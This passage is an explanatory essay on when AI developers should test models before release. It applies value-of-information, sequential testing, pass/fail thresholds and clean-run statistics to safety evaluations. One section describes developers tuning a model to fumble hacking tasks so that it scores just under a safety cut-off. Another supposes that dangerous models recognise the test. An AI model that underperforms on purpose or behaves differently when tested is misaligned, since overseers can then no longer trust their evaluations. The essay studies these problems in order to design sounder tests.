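As companies give more work to AI agents, the agents may have to decide whether to check something before acting. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested four models with a benchmark called SAFE. In each scenario, the model could deploy a system immediately or first inspect evidence about its safety, which usually meant losing points. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and canceling scored zero.

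If every problem led to a failure, inspecting would save, on average, 150 points times the probability of a problem. That is 15 points at a probability of 10 percent and 105 at 70 percent, so the score-maximizing choice is to decline a 60-point inspection in the first case and accept it in the second. But raising the stated probability from 10 to 70 percent increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. Severity had a much larger effect. OpenAI's o3, for example, inspected 15 percent of the time when problems were negligible and 89 percent when they were serious. Some of the weak response to probability is reasonable, because the scenarios included problems too trivial to be worth inspecting for. Yet the models' explanations relied almost entirely on expected value. In a follow-up experiment, over 90 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations mentioned the higher probability,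 but its decision changed in only 30 percent of cases.

### Several tests in a row

A developer that can run several tests has to decide after each result whether to stop. Suppose its other tests are as accurate as the first and their errors are independent. Repeating the first test would not give independent errors, since a model that wrongly passed it once would probably do so again.

After one pass, the first model's probability of danger is 2.4 percent, so another test could still change the decision. A second test is worth about 1.4 units. If the model passes that too, the probability falls to 0.5 percent, and even perfect information would be worth only 0.55 units. The developer should then stop testing unless another test takes very few resources.

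After a fail, the probability is 47 percent. A pass on one more test would lower it only to 16 percent, which is still too high to release the model, so it would be a mistake to treat that pass as canceling the fail. One more test on its own is therefore worth nothing. But a plan to run two more tests and release the model only if it passes both is worth 0.26 units, and the same plan with three tests is worth 1.55. A developer that considered only the next test would stop testing too early.

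Stopping when the results look good also invalidates an ordinary 95 percent confidence bound, which assumes that testers fixed the number of trials in advance. If they check the bound repeatedly and stop as soon as it looks low enough, it will be wrong more than 5 percent of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound on the probability that the next task will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen. This bound remains valid no matter when testers stop.

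Their method resembles a gambler making a series of bets against a claim, such as that the next run has at least a 1 percent chance of revealing a new kind of failure. The gambler gains a little after each run that reveals no new kind of failure and loses much more after a run that does. If the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to make money under any rule for when to stop betting, so a large profit is evidence against the claim. The true probability falls as testers discover more failures, so Li and colleagues combine bets that start at different times. On records of real coding agents, their bound on this probability was tighter than a standard one that is valid only for a fixed number of trials.

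*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses related methods to let testers choose each case based on earlier results, as red-teamers do, while limiting the chance of a false finding.

These methods make a stopping rule statistically valid, but they do not determine how low the bound must be before testing stops. Li and colleagues leave the developer to choose that tolerance. If the developer classes both as failures, a new way of formatting a file wrongly counts as much toward the bound as a new way of deleting a database. A developer deciding when to stop therefore still has to consider how much harm an undiscovered failure could do.

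### Releases that cannot be undone

A company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, though it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that models suspected of being able to help create weapons of mass destruction need thorough testing before their weights are released. Users can remove the safeguards, and later improvements may give the model abilities it did not show in the tests.

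*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzed a similar choice about whether to develop a wilderness. If people may later learn how valuable the wilderness is, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible action and an opportunity to learn more.

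To apply this to the running example, suppose that both kinds of loss build up evenly over a year, that the test takes a month, and that withdrawing a model stops the harm. The expected losses are then:

| Prior | Publish the weights now | Offer the model on company servers now, withdraw it if it fails | Wait for the test, release if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.05 |
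| 3 percent | 3.00 | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| 10 percent | 10.00 | 3.08 | 2.62 |

At a prior of 3 percent, which is below the decision threshold, a developer that ignored the coming test would publish the weights. Waiting for the test would more than halve its expected loss. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of what one learns by waiting from the net benefit of waiting. Here the learning is worth about 1.8 units and the delay adds about 0.2 to the expected loss, so the net benefit of waiting is about 1.6.

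Offering the model on company servers during the test is better still at 3 percent. It exposes the public to one month of possible harm and avoids one month of delay, so the original threshold of 4.8 percent applies to this choice. This gives the developer a simple policy:

- below 0.6 percent, publishing the weights is acceptable, because the test could not change the decision
- from 0.6 to 4.8 percent, offer the model on company servers while testing it
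- from 4.8 to 18 percent, test before any release
- above 18 percent, hold the model back unless a better test is available

The second policy works only if withdrawing the model stops the harm. If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe in its first month, withdrawing it afterwards would be too late, and the developer should treat even a release on its own servers as irreversible.

Waiting also accomplishes less if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares policies for releasing a model useful for both attack and defense. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to steal, copy or otherwise obtain a substitute, while ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years, so withholding the model gives these attackers a head start. Publishing it may still be the wrong choice, because unsophisticated attackers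 have few other ways to get a comparable model and would gain almost its full capability.

A compromise is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This works only if the defenders are protected before the publication date and before attackers find a substitute. The probability of that is only about 52 percent with Commey's baseline rate for attackers, a six-month head start, and defenders who need six months on average. Each policy in the paper is best under some assumptions, and the results depend heavily on the input ranges chosen. A developer considering open weights may therefore learn more from studying how soon attackers could find a substitute than from running another capability test.

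### Releases that produce evidence

Some evidence is available only after people start using a model. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), seven developers disclose the stages of their releases. Google describes testing a model internally, then giving it to trusted outside testers and then to a small share of users, checking that protections work before each expansion.

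The 2026 paper *Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes a similar argument about companies adopting AI. It treats a pilot as a limited payment for information, after which the company can still abandon the project. It also repeats a warning from earlier research that a sequence of decisions is an option only if the company can really stop and its possible losses are limited. A staged release fails the first condition if each stage follows automatically after a few weeks, because nothing the developer learns will change the next step.

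Health agencies have worked out the logic of staged approval in more detail. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four decisions an agency can make about a new treatment. The comparison with AI in the middle column is approximate.

| Decision | Closest AI release | When it is usually appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | General release | The treatment is expected to be worthwhile, and more research is not worth its cost |
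| Approve with research | General release with monitoring | More research is worthwhile and can continue after approval |
| Only in research | Access for selected users within a study | Research is worthwhile, but approval would prevent it or commit costs that nobody can recover |
| Reject | Hold back | The treatment is not expected to be worthwhile, and neither is more research |

Claxton and colleagues show that limiting a treatment to use "only in research" can be right even when the agency expects the treatment to be worthwhile. An agency that looked only at the expected benefit would approve or reject the treatment outright, and would often be wrong. Once a treatment is widely available, patients may not agree to join a randomized trial, so early approval can help today's patients but deprive future ones of the trial's evidence. Even if the trial could continue after approval, the agency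 may prefer to wait if approval means buying equipment that would be useless after a bad result.

Conversely, an agency may approve a treatment it expects to be slightly harmful on balance if the necessary evidence, such as the rate of a rare side effect, can come only from widespread use. Claxton and colleagues require the research to be worth more than the harm done in the meantime. This argument would be hard to apply to a model that might cause a catastrophe, because gathering the evidence could mean letting the catastrophe happen.

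Their earlier report, *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011), identifies a practical weakness of approving first and researching later. NICE, the body that issues this guidance in England, had no good way to make manufacturers finish the research, because withdrawing a treatment from patients for that reason alone seemed unethical, and a threat to do so did not seem believable. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a model that millions of people already relied on. The report proposes predictable rules, so that manufacturers know which evidence they need and have a reason to collect it before launch.

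### Without a reliable prior

The 10 percent prior is a guess. Varying it changes some of the conclusions from these calculations but not others.

Following the original test is still the right decision for any prior from 0.6 to 18 percent, so a committee whose members have priors of 2, 5 and 15 percent can agree on it. If running the test adds 0.3 units of loss, it is worth running for priors from 1 to 17 percent. Following the test increases the expected loss by only 0.1 units if the true prior is 0.5 percent and by 0.4 if it is 20 percent. At 50 percent, however, the increase is 7.75 units, so the developer needs good reason to think that the model is probably acceptable.

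The weaker test, with a sensitivity of 0.50, is worthless at a prior of 10 percent, but it can change the decision at any prior from 1.0 to 8.3 percent. At 5 percent it is worth almost 1.8 units, so a developer that is unsure whether the prior is 5 or 10 percent should not reject it as useless.

The sensitivity and specificity are also uncertain. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) point out in *Value of Partial Information* that the classic theory assumes decision-makers know how their evidence arises, when they often know this only in part. If dangerous models recognize the original test half the time, the test can change the decision only for priors from 1.2 to 7.0 percent. The committee members with priors of 2 and 5 percent should still follow it, but the member with a prior of 15 percent should not.

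The losses have an even larger effect on when the original test is useful:

| Loss ratio | Priors at which the test can change the decision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 to 31 percent |
| 20 | 0.6 to 18 percent |
| 100 | 0.12 to 4.3 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.45 percent |

At a ratio of 1,000, the test is useful only for models that the developer already considers very likely to be acceptable. If a model has a 10 percent prior probability of being unacceptable, a test with the same specificity would need a sensitivity above 99 percent before a pass could justify release. The exact prior hardly matters here, because even at 5 percent the test would need a sensitivity above 98 percent.

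## When a pass/fail result is enough and when it misleads

The developer's hacking test produces a score, but the calculations so far use only the pass or fail set by the cut-off. This discards information, though sometimes the developer loses nothing by it.

### Why a score is never worse than a pass or fail

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one experiment is more informative than another, meaning that a decision-maker who sees its result can do at least as well as one who sees the other's, whatever the available actions and losses. He described an experiment by the probability of each result in each possible state of the world. For a safety test, these are the probabilities of each score if the model is dangerous and if it is acceptable.

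Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as useful as a second to any single decision-maker whenever someone could reproduce the second's results from the first's, adding randomness such as a coin toss if necessary. A score and its pass/fail version meet this condition, because anyone who knows the score and the cut-off can work out whether the model passed, then act as they would have on the pass/fail result alone. Converting a score to pass/fail therefore can't improve the best decision available to a single decision-maker.

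Conversely, with only two states, such as dangerous and acceptable, a test that is at least as good as another for every decision can be used to generate the other's results. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, adds that in this case the comparison depends only on the two error rates. A test is better for everyone only if its ROC curve is nowhere below the other's. When the curves cross, the better test depends on the losses and the prior.

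QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states that anyone who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule can attain at least as high an expected utility with a more informative signal as with a less informative one, though they won't necessarily do so. A committee that misreads a score could do worse than one that follows a simple pass/fail rule.

### Three scores and two actions

Suppose the developer replaces its hacking tasks with a test that has the same sensitivity and specificity but gives each model a low, middle or high score. Only a high score counts as a fail. The prior is still 10 percent.

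| Score | Probability if dangerous | Probability if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.083 | 0.9 percent |
| Middle | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 5.3 percent |
| High | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 47 percent |

The 2.4 percent probability of danger for a model that passes is an average across two groups. For models with a low score, the probability is well below the decision threshold of 4.8 percent. For those with a middle score it is above the threshold, so the developer should hold them back.

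With the old cut-off, the expected loss is still 2.45. Releasing dangerous models with a middle score accounts for 0.10 × 0.15 × 100 = 1.50 of it. If the developer also fails models with a middle score, it avoids that loss but holds back acceptable models with the same score, which adds a loss of 0.90 × 0.30 × 5 = 1.35. The total falls to 2.30.

The new pass/fail rule already leads to the best action after each of the three scores, so knowing the full score would not reduce the loss any further. With two actions, any decision rule sorts the scores into those that lead to release and those that don't, and a pass/fail result can show which group a score is in. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) call this idea a recommendation principle in *Test Design under Falsification* and use it to limit their search for the best approval test to tests with two signals, "approve" and "reject".

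A developer could not have achieved this with the old pass/fail result alone. The new cut-off holds back 40 percent of acceptable models and catches 95 percent of dangerous ones. To hold back the same share of acceptable models using only the pass/fail result, a developer would have to hold back every model that failed and a random third of those that passed. This would catch 87 percent of the dangerous models.

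### Adding a restricted release

Now suppose the developer can also release the model with restrictions. The restrictions prevent most of the harm from a dangerous model, so this action causes a loss of 30 units if the model is dangerous and 1 unit if it is acceptable. The table gives each action's contribution to the expected loss after each score. For example, a restricted release after a middle score contributes 0.10 × 0.15 × 30 + 0.90 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.72.

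| Score | Release | Restrict | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.70 |
| Middle | 1.50 | 0.72 | 1.35 |
| High | 8.00 | 2.49 | 0.45 |

A developer that knows the score should release after a low score, restrict after a middle one and hold back after a high one. Its expected loss is 0.50 + 0.72 + 0.45 = 1.67.

With pass/fail, it has to choose one action for two of the scores:

- If only a high score fails, the best action after a pass is to restrict (0.69 + 0.72 = 1.41) and the best after a fail is to hold back (0.45). The total is 1.86.
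- If middle and high scores both fail, the developer should release after a pass (0.50) and hold back after a fail (1.35 + 0.45 = 1.80). The total is 2.30.

The best pass/fail rule therefore loses 1.86. The cut-off that was worse with two actions is now better, so a developer that introduces a restricted release should reconsider its cut-offs.

The difference is 0.19 units because, with only a pass/fail result, the developer restricts some low-scoring models that it should have released in full. Without any test, the best action would be a restricted release, with an expected loss of 3.9. The full score reduces that loss by 2.23 units and the best pass/fail result reduces it by 2.04, so pass/fail retains over 90 percent of the full score's value here.

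### Other people and later decisions

If a developer publishes a result for other people to use, one cut-off can't suit them all when their losses differ. In the two-action example, a company with a loss ratio of 10 should release a model with a middle score, but one with a ratio of 20 should not, because the decision changes at 18. A regulator with a ratio of 100 has a threshold of 1.0 percent, so it could accept a model if it knew the score was low, but not if it knew only that the model had passed at the old cut-off.

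Different priors cause the same difficulty. Suppose the developer applies its new cut-off to the second model, whose prior is 1 percent. It would hold back 40 percent of acceptable models, and its expected loss would be about 2.0, twice the loss from releasing the model untested. A more careful developer would calculate that a model that fails at this cut-off has only a 2.3 percent probability of being dangerous, and would ignore the result. If it knew the score, it would hold the model back only when the score was high, reducing its expected loss to about 0.7.

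Medicine has had similar disagreements. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, report that American heart associations lowered the accepted thresholds for preventing cardiovascular disease in 2013, and that a federal task force later raised them. Wynants and colleagues recommend reporting how a prediction model performs at several thresholds.

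A pass/fail result that is enough for one decision can mislead the next, when the developer combines it with new evidence. Suppose the developer records only that a model failed at the new cut-off, and the model later gets a low score on a second, independent test. The combined probability of danger appears to be about 2.2 percent, which would justify release. But if the first score was high, the correct figure is 6.9 percent and the developer should hold the model back. If the first score was middle, the correct figure is 0.5 percent.

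Pass/fail results also leave less information for researchers who analyze them later. In *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006) explain that splitting a normally distributed measurement at its median is like discarding a third of the data. They accept that doctors need two categories when deciding whether to treat, but object to using them in the analysis. This suggests that an AI company can use a pass/fail rule to decide on a release as long as it keeps and shares the scores.

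### Scores near the cut-off

Altman and Royston (2006) complain in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that researchers treat people on either side of a cut-off as very different, even though they can be nearly identical. In *RISED*, a framework for checking medical AI before hospitals use it, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) moved a prediction model's threshold across a wide range. This changed the classification of up to 49 percent of the diabetes patients in a set of American hospital records.

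When there are only two actions and the cut-off is in the right place, a mistake near it adds little expected loss. After a middle score, the expected loss is 5.3 units for releasing the model and 4.7 for holding it back, so the developer would be right to regard the decision as a close call. The greater harm in hiding a borderline score is that nobody knows to look further or consider a restricted release.

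### Cut-offs chosen for other reasons

A pass/fail result can also mislead because someone chose the threshold to make a statistic look good. Wynants and colleagues show this with the statistical model for ovarian tumors discussed earlier. Classifying a woman as high-risk above a 31 percent probability of cancer gives the fewest wrong classifications. But they estimate that the benefit of detecting a cancer is 16 times the harm of an unnecessary intervention, so the threshold should be about 6 percent. Among a thousand women like those in their data, lowering it from 31 to 6 percent would detect about 41 more cancers but also cause about 142 more false alarms.

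Researchers sometimes try every possible cut-off and keep the one that gives the most impressive difference between the groups. Royston and colleagues warn that this raises the false positive rate from the nominal 5 percent to between 25 and 50 percent. In a trial of patients with liver disease, they searched for the best age for dividing patients by risk of death. The best cut-off was 45 when they considered age alone and 65 after they adjusted for other factors. Dividing at 65 made the older group's death rate seem 4.2 times the younger group's, but a method that partly corrects for the search gave a typical figure of 1.8.

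Even a cut-off that separates the groups well may be irrelevant to the decision. The correction to *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* explains that if mortality rises steadily with a risk factor, the statistically best cut-off will usually be near the middle of whatever population the study used, but the right cut-off for treatment depends on how well treatment works. Similarly, the cut-off that best separates this year's AI models from last year's is little help in deciding which of them to release.

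### The case for bright lines

Blackwell's result concerns one decision-maker who wants to make the best decision. A company deciding whether to release its own AI system has a commercial interest in releasing it, and other people need to check its decision. In that situation, a simple rule may lead to better decisions than a richer assessment.

Suppose the first model gets a middle score, giving a 5.3 percent probability of danger. A team that wants to release it could argue that the prior was 9 percent, not 10. That would lower the posterior to 4.7 percent, just below the threshold, and nobody could prove the team wrong. If the company had decided in advance to hold back every model with a middle or high score, this argument would not help. The rule matters less after a high score, because the team would have to argue that the prior was only 0.6 percent to get below the threshold.

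A clear pass/fail threshold is also easier for outsiders to enforce. An auditor can repeat a test and count how many tasks a model completes, but can't easily check whether a committee honestly believed that the probability of danger was 4.7 percent. Bellibatlu and colleagues prefer verdicts to continuous scores partly because a score can obscure whether a system has met the threshold. They cite earlier research in which publishing the measured bias of named companies' systems prompted those companies to fix the systems.

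A pass/fail result works only if the threshold is precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI only 20 percent for how well it defined its risk tolerance. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to the review, this definition does not specify how many thousands, and OpenAI did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to it.

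The standard of evidence also affects which products companies submit. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* that a lower standard encourages drug companies to run more trials of drugs that are less likely to work. If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a company can expect to profit from testing a useless drug that has only a 5 percent chance of approval. For AI, a lenient test could raise the prior probability that a submitted model is unsafe, because developers would submit more models they had doubts about.

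A company or regulator can also commit in advance to a graded rule. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) describe a regulator that announces several evidence milestones and grants wider market access as a drug reaches each one. They measure evidence much as Li and colleagues do, by the winnings of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the claim that the drug is ineffective. If the drug is ineffective, the probability that the winnings ever reach a level *a* is at most 1/*a*.

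Suppose entering the trial costs $10 million. The regulator could grant access worth $50 million when the evidence reaches 10, and further access worth $100 million when it reaches 20. A company with an ineffective drug can expect to receive at most 50/10 + 100/20 = $10 million, so it can't expect a profit, even if it chooses when to stop the trial. This would deter a company from submitting a useless product, but for AI the regulator would also have to limit the public's expected losses, because a developer's profit from a dangerous model could be small compared with the harm.

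Bright-line rules are therefore most useful when the decision-maker has a strong incentive to misread the evidence and outsiders can check the test. Many of their advantages come from fixing the rule in advance, which does not require reducing the evidence to pass or fail. Companies differ in how much they rely on such rules, and Anthropic has moved from fixed safety levels toward written arguments about risk.

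### Tuning a model to the cut-off

Developers who know the cut-off can train a model to score just below it. Suppose a model fails the safety test if it completes 50 percent or more of the hacking tasks. A developer whose model completes 52 percent could train it to refuse or fumble a few of them. The model would then pass, although it would be almost as dangerous as before.

Perez-Richet and Skreta analyze this kind of manipulation, using the example of car manufacturers that installed "defeat devices" to reduce emissions only during testing. In their model, a manufacturer can secretly make a product look better than it is, but cheating costs more the further the faked result is from the truth. The regulator should therefore set a stricter standard for the test than the one it wants products to meet. Manufacturers whose products meet the real standard but miss the stricter one will cheat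 a little and pass, which does no harm. If cheating is expensive enough, manufacturers whose products fall below the real standard won't find it worthwhile, so the regulator will approve all the products that meet the real standard and no others.

When cheating is cheaper, the regulator has to approve some substandard products at random, so that their makers have less to gain from cheating. That policy would be hard to defend for dangerous AI models. If the regulator can detect cheating, it can instead treat a good result as weaker evidence when it finds signs of manipulation. This requires more than two possible test results, so graded results are useful even though the regulator can only approve or reject. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when cheating is cheap, and that when cheating costs nothing, the test provides useful information only if the regulator can detect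 cheating.

Whether a regulator can commit in advance also affects how it should test. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) consider an employer who can hire a worker, fire them or continue their probation, while a bad worker can pay to imitate a good one. An employer who can commit in advance should keep the test the same throughout probation, even when nearly certain about the worker. One who can't commit will generally use tests that produce only passes or only failures.

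Publishing scores would let outsiders notice if a company's models repeatedly scored just under the cut-off. Companies would still have an incentive to tune their models, because the release decision would still change at some score.

### A third verdict

A compromise is to let a test be inconclusive. In *RISED*, a system passes only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for its result is on the acceptable side of the limit, and fails only if the whole interval is on the other side. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", and testers need more data.

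Suppose a model fails a hacking test if its true success rate is 50 percent or more, and it completes 46 of 100 independent tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 56 percent, so the result is inconclusive. If it had completed 460 of 1,000 tasks, the interval would run from about 43 to 49 percent and the model would pass.

The middle score in the running example is inconclusive for a different reason. Even if the testers know the score exactly, it leaves the probability of danger close to the decision threshold. More questions of the same kind would not help, so the developer needs a different test. With two actions, a second test that is independent and as accurate as the original pass/fail test would reduce expected loss by 3.2 units after a middle score, by 0.2 after a low score and not at all after a high one. If running the second test adds 0.5 units of loss,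 the developer should run it only after a middle score, for a total expected loss of 1.53. The old pass/fail result would not show which models had middle scores, so the developer would have to retest every model that passed, and the total would be 1.67.

A company could use "inconclusive" results to avoid failing. Suppose it may release a model unless the model clearly fails, meaning the whole interval is above 50 percent. If the model's true rate is 55 percent, it has about an 18 percent chance of clearly failing a test with 100 tasks and about an 89 percent chance with 1,000 tasks, so the company would have a reason to run the smaller test.

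*R-BED* prevents this by never treating an unresolved claim as safe. Its rules prohibit full deployment while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm remains unresolved. A restricted release requires a control outside the model that has been shown to keep that harm from reaching people. Limiting the release to a small percentage of users does not count as such a control. This is sensible for a model that might help build a weapon, since one user could be enough. The framework is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

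Some evaluators allow a third verdict besides pass and fail but limit when graders can use it. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated company, tells graders to choose pass or fail whenever the claim is clear and the evidence supports a decision. If they choose "undecidable", the whole run has no score until someone fixes the claim or grades it again. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), some calculations gave favorable results but lacked the required evidence that they had converged. The evaluators marked them for adjudication instead of passing them, without changing any criteria.

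### Fixed actions for bands of scores

A developer choosing among more than two actions can keep the advantages of a fixed rule by dividing the possible results into bands and assigning an action to each. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies could set multiple risk thresholds, each triggering different safety measures. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes a "yellow line" below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Models below the line would need only basic testing, and models that cross it would need stricter checks. *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026) ties each pattern of evidence to a default response. When the evidence is insufficient or conflicting, the default is to collect more, redesign the system or defer the decision.

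A few bands can be enough even for purposes beyond the immediate decision. Altman and Royston note that dividing a measurement into four or five bands can lose fairly little information. Wynants and colleagues generally prefer continuous estimates, but recommend bands with fixed actions for emergencies, when doctors have little time to think.

In the running example, three bands give the same expected loss as the full score, 1.67. The developer finds the boundaries by comparing neighboring actions. Releasing the model and restricting it have the same expected loss when 100p = 30p + (1 − p), where p is the probability of danger, so the first boundary is 1.4 percent. Restricting it and holding it back have the same expected loss when 30p + (1 − p) = 5(1 − p), so the second is 11.8 percent. The developer should release the model below 1.4 percent, restrict it between the two boundaries and hold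 it back above 11.8 percent.

These boundaries are probabilities of danger, and the same test score can imply different probabilities for different models. For the second model, a middle score means a probability of 0.5 percent and a high score means 7.5 percent, so the developer should release the model after a middle score and restrict it after a high one. If the developer used the first model's score bands, it would restrict the model after a middle score and hold it back after a high one, raising its expected loss from 0.54 to 0.89. Score bands are easier for an auditor to check, but the developer has to set them separately for models with very different priors.

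## How much a clean test result proves

In many safety tests, testers send the model a fixed set of prompts and count the answers that a grader marks as harmful. Developers most want a clean result, with no harmful answers. But a model that sometimes gives harmful answers can still get a clean result, especially if the test is short or the harm is rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of prompts, and the prompts are independent. The probability of a clean run on n prompts is:

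(1 − p)^n

The highest harm rate reasonably compatible with a clean run is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent. That value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication.

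AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean run on it gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174, with 95 percent confidence. A model with a higher rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of a clean run. The probability that the rate is below 0.57 percent is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the developer believed before the test.

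Kaur calculates how often models with various harm rates would get a clean test result. The largest of the paper's eight test sets has 2,100 prompts.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 percent | under 0.1 percent | under 0.1 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59 percent | 12 percent | under 0.1 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 percent | 81 percent | 37 percent |
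| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 percent | 98 percent | 90 percent |

A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would probably pass AdvBench with no failures. If users made a million such requests a day, it would give about 1,000 harmful answers.

The upper limit from the rule of three can mislead people who use it to make decisions. Suppose one model has no failures in 100 prompts and another has one. If a developer used the rule of three for the first model and the observed rate for the second, their estimated failure rates would be 3 percent and 1 percent, so the model with the better result would look three times as bad. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and adds that estimates become even more pessimistic when people combine several upper limits.

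*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using a prior that reflects everything known about the event. Priors meant to assume nothing can lead to different estimates. After 520 clean prompts, two standard ones give average harm rates of 0.19 and 0.10 percent.

### How many clean prompts a release decision needs

For a release decision, the developer needs the likelihood ratio of the clean run. Kaur compares a dangerous model, whose harm rate is p, with an acceptable one whose rate is half as high:

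likelihood ratio of a clean run = ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2))^n

The rate that counts as dangerous depends on how often people will make such requests and how much harm each answer can do. If the dangerous rate is 0.1 percent, a clean run on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. In the running example, this lowers the probability of danger from 10 to 7.9 percent, which is still above the decision threshold of 4.8 percent. If the dangerous rate is 1 percent, the likelihood ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls to 0.8 percent, so the developer should release the model.

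To bring the probability of danger below the decision threshold, the clean run needs a likelihood ratio below 1 ÷ (loss ratio × prior odds). For rare harms, this requires approximately:

n = 2 × ln(loss ratio × prior odds) ÷ p

The table gives the exact number of clean prompts for three dangerous rates. The last row is Kaur's own example.

| Loss ratio | Prior probability of danger | Rate of 1 percent | Rate of 0.1 percent | Rate of 0.01 percent |
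|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 percent | 159 | 1,596 | 15,969 |
| 100 | 10 percent | 478 | 4,813 | 48,156 |
| 1,000 | 10 percent | 936 | 9,414 | 94,204 |
| 100 | 50 percent | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

If the harm is ten times rarer, the developer needs ten times as many prompts. But raising the loss ratio from 100 to 1,000 only about doubles the number of prompts, because that number depends on the logarithm of the ratio. High stakes alone therefore don't make a convincing clean result impractical, but very rare harms do. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Even a clean run of that size can't halve the odds of danger if the dangerous rate is below about 1 in 72,000, and Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for such harms.

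Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, but anyone can check these figures with a calculator.

### What counts as an acceptable harm rate

The sample sizes depend heavily on comparing a dangerous rate with half that rate. If acceptable models almost never gave harmful answers, the tests would need about half as many prompts. In Kaur's example, with a dangerous rate of 0.1 percent, the number would fall from 9,204 to 4,603. If acceptable models gave harmful answers 0.09 percent of the time, it would rise to about 46,000.

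The comparison also determines how likely an acceptable model is to have a clean run. If its harm rate is 0.05 percent, it has only a 1 percent chance of answering 9,204 prompts without a failure. A developer that required a clean run of that length would hold back nearly every such model.

In that case, the developer should run a larger test and count the failures. On 30,000 prompts, an acceptable model would give about 15 harmful answers and a dangerous one about 30. Fifteen harmful answers would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.01, the same as a clean run on 9,204 prompts. Kaur's formula correctly describes what a clean run would prove, but it is a good guide to test size only when acceptable models hardly ever fail.

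The formula also assumes that all dangerous models fail at the same rate. Suppose half of them fail on 1 prompt in 100 and half on 1 in 10,000, while acceptable models never fail. A clean run on 520 prompts nearly rules out a model that fails at the higher rate, but is only weak evidence against one that fails at the lower rate. In the running example, the probability of danger would fall from 10 to 5.0 percent, and the developer should still hold the model back. Quadrupling the test to 2,100 prompts would lower the probability only to 4.3 percent.

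### Comparing a clean run with one failure

Kaur also works out when a clean run is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. The next table applies this calculation to 520 prompts and the running example's 10 percent prior, again assuming that acceptable models have half the dangerous rate.

| Dangerous rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean run | Probability of danger | Likelihood ratio of one failure | Probability of danger |
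|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.073 | 0.8 percent | 0.15 | 1.6 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 0.27 | 2.9 percent | 0.54 | 5.7 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.77 | 7.9 percent | 1.54 | 15 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 0.97 | 9.8 percent | 1.95 | 18 percent |

If a dangerous model would give harmful answers more than about 0.13 percent of the time, the clean run changes the odds more than one failure does. Above about 0.27 percent, one failure is evidence that the model is acceptable. At 1 percent, for example, a dangerous model would give about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one is reassuring.

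For rare harms, one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model is dangerous, while a clean run hardly changes them. The failure would be much stronger evidence if acceptable models almost never failed. It would also be stronger if the developer wanted to know whether the model can produce a certain output at all, such as workable instructions for a weapon, because one reproducible example would prove that it can. The developer could not rule out that ability with any number of clean prompts.

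### Prompts that are not independent

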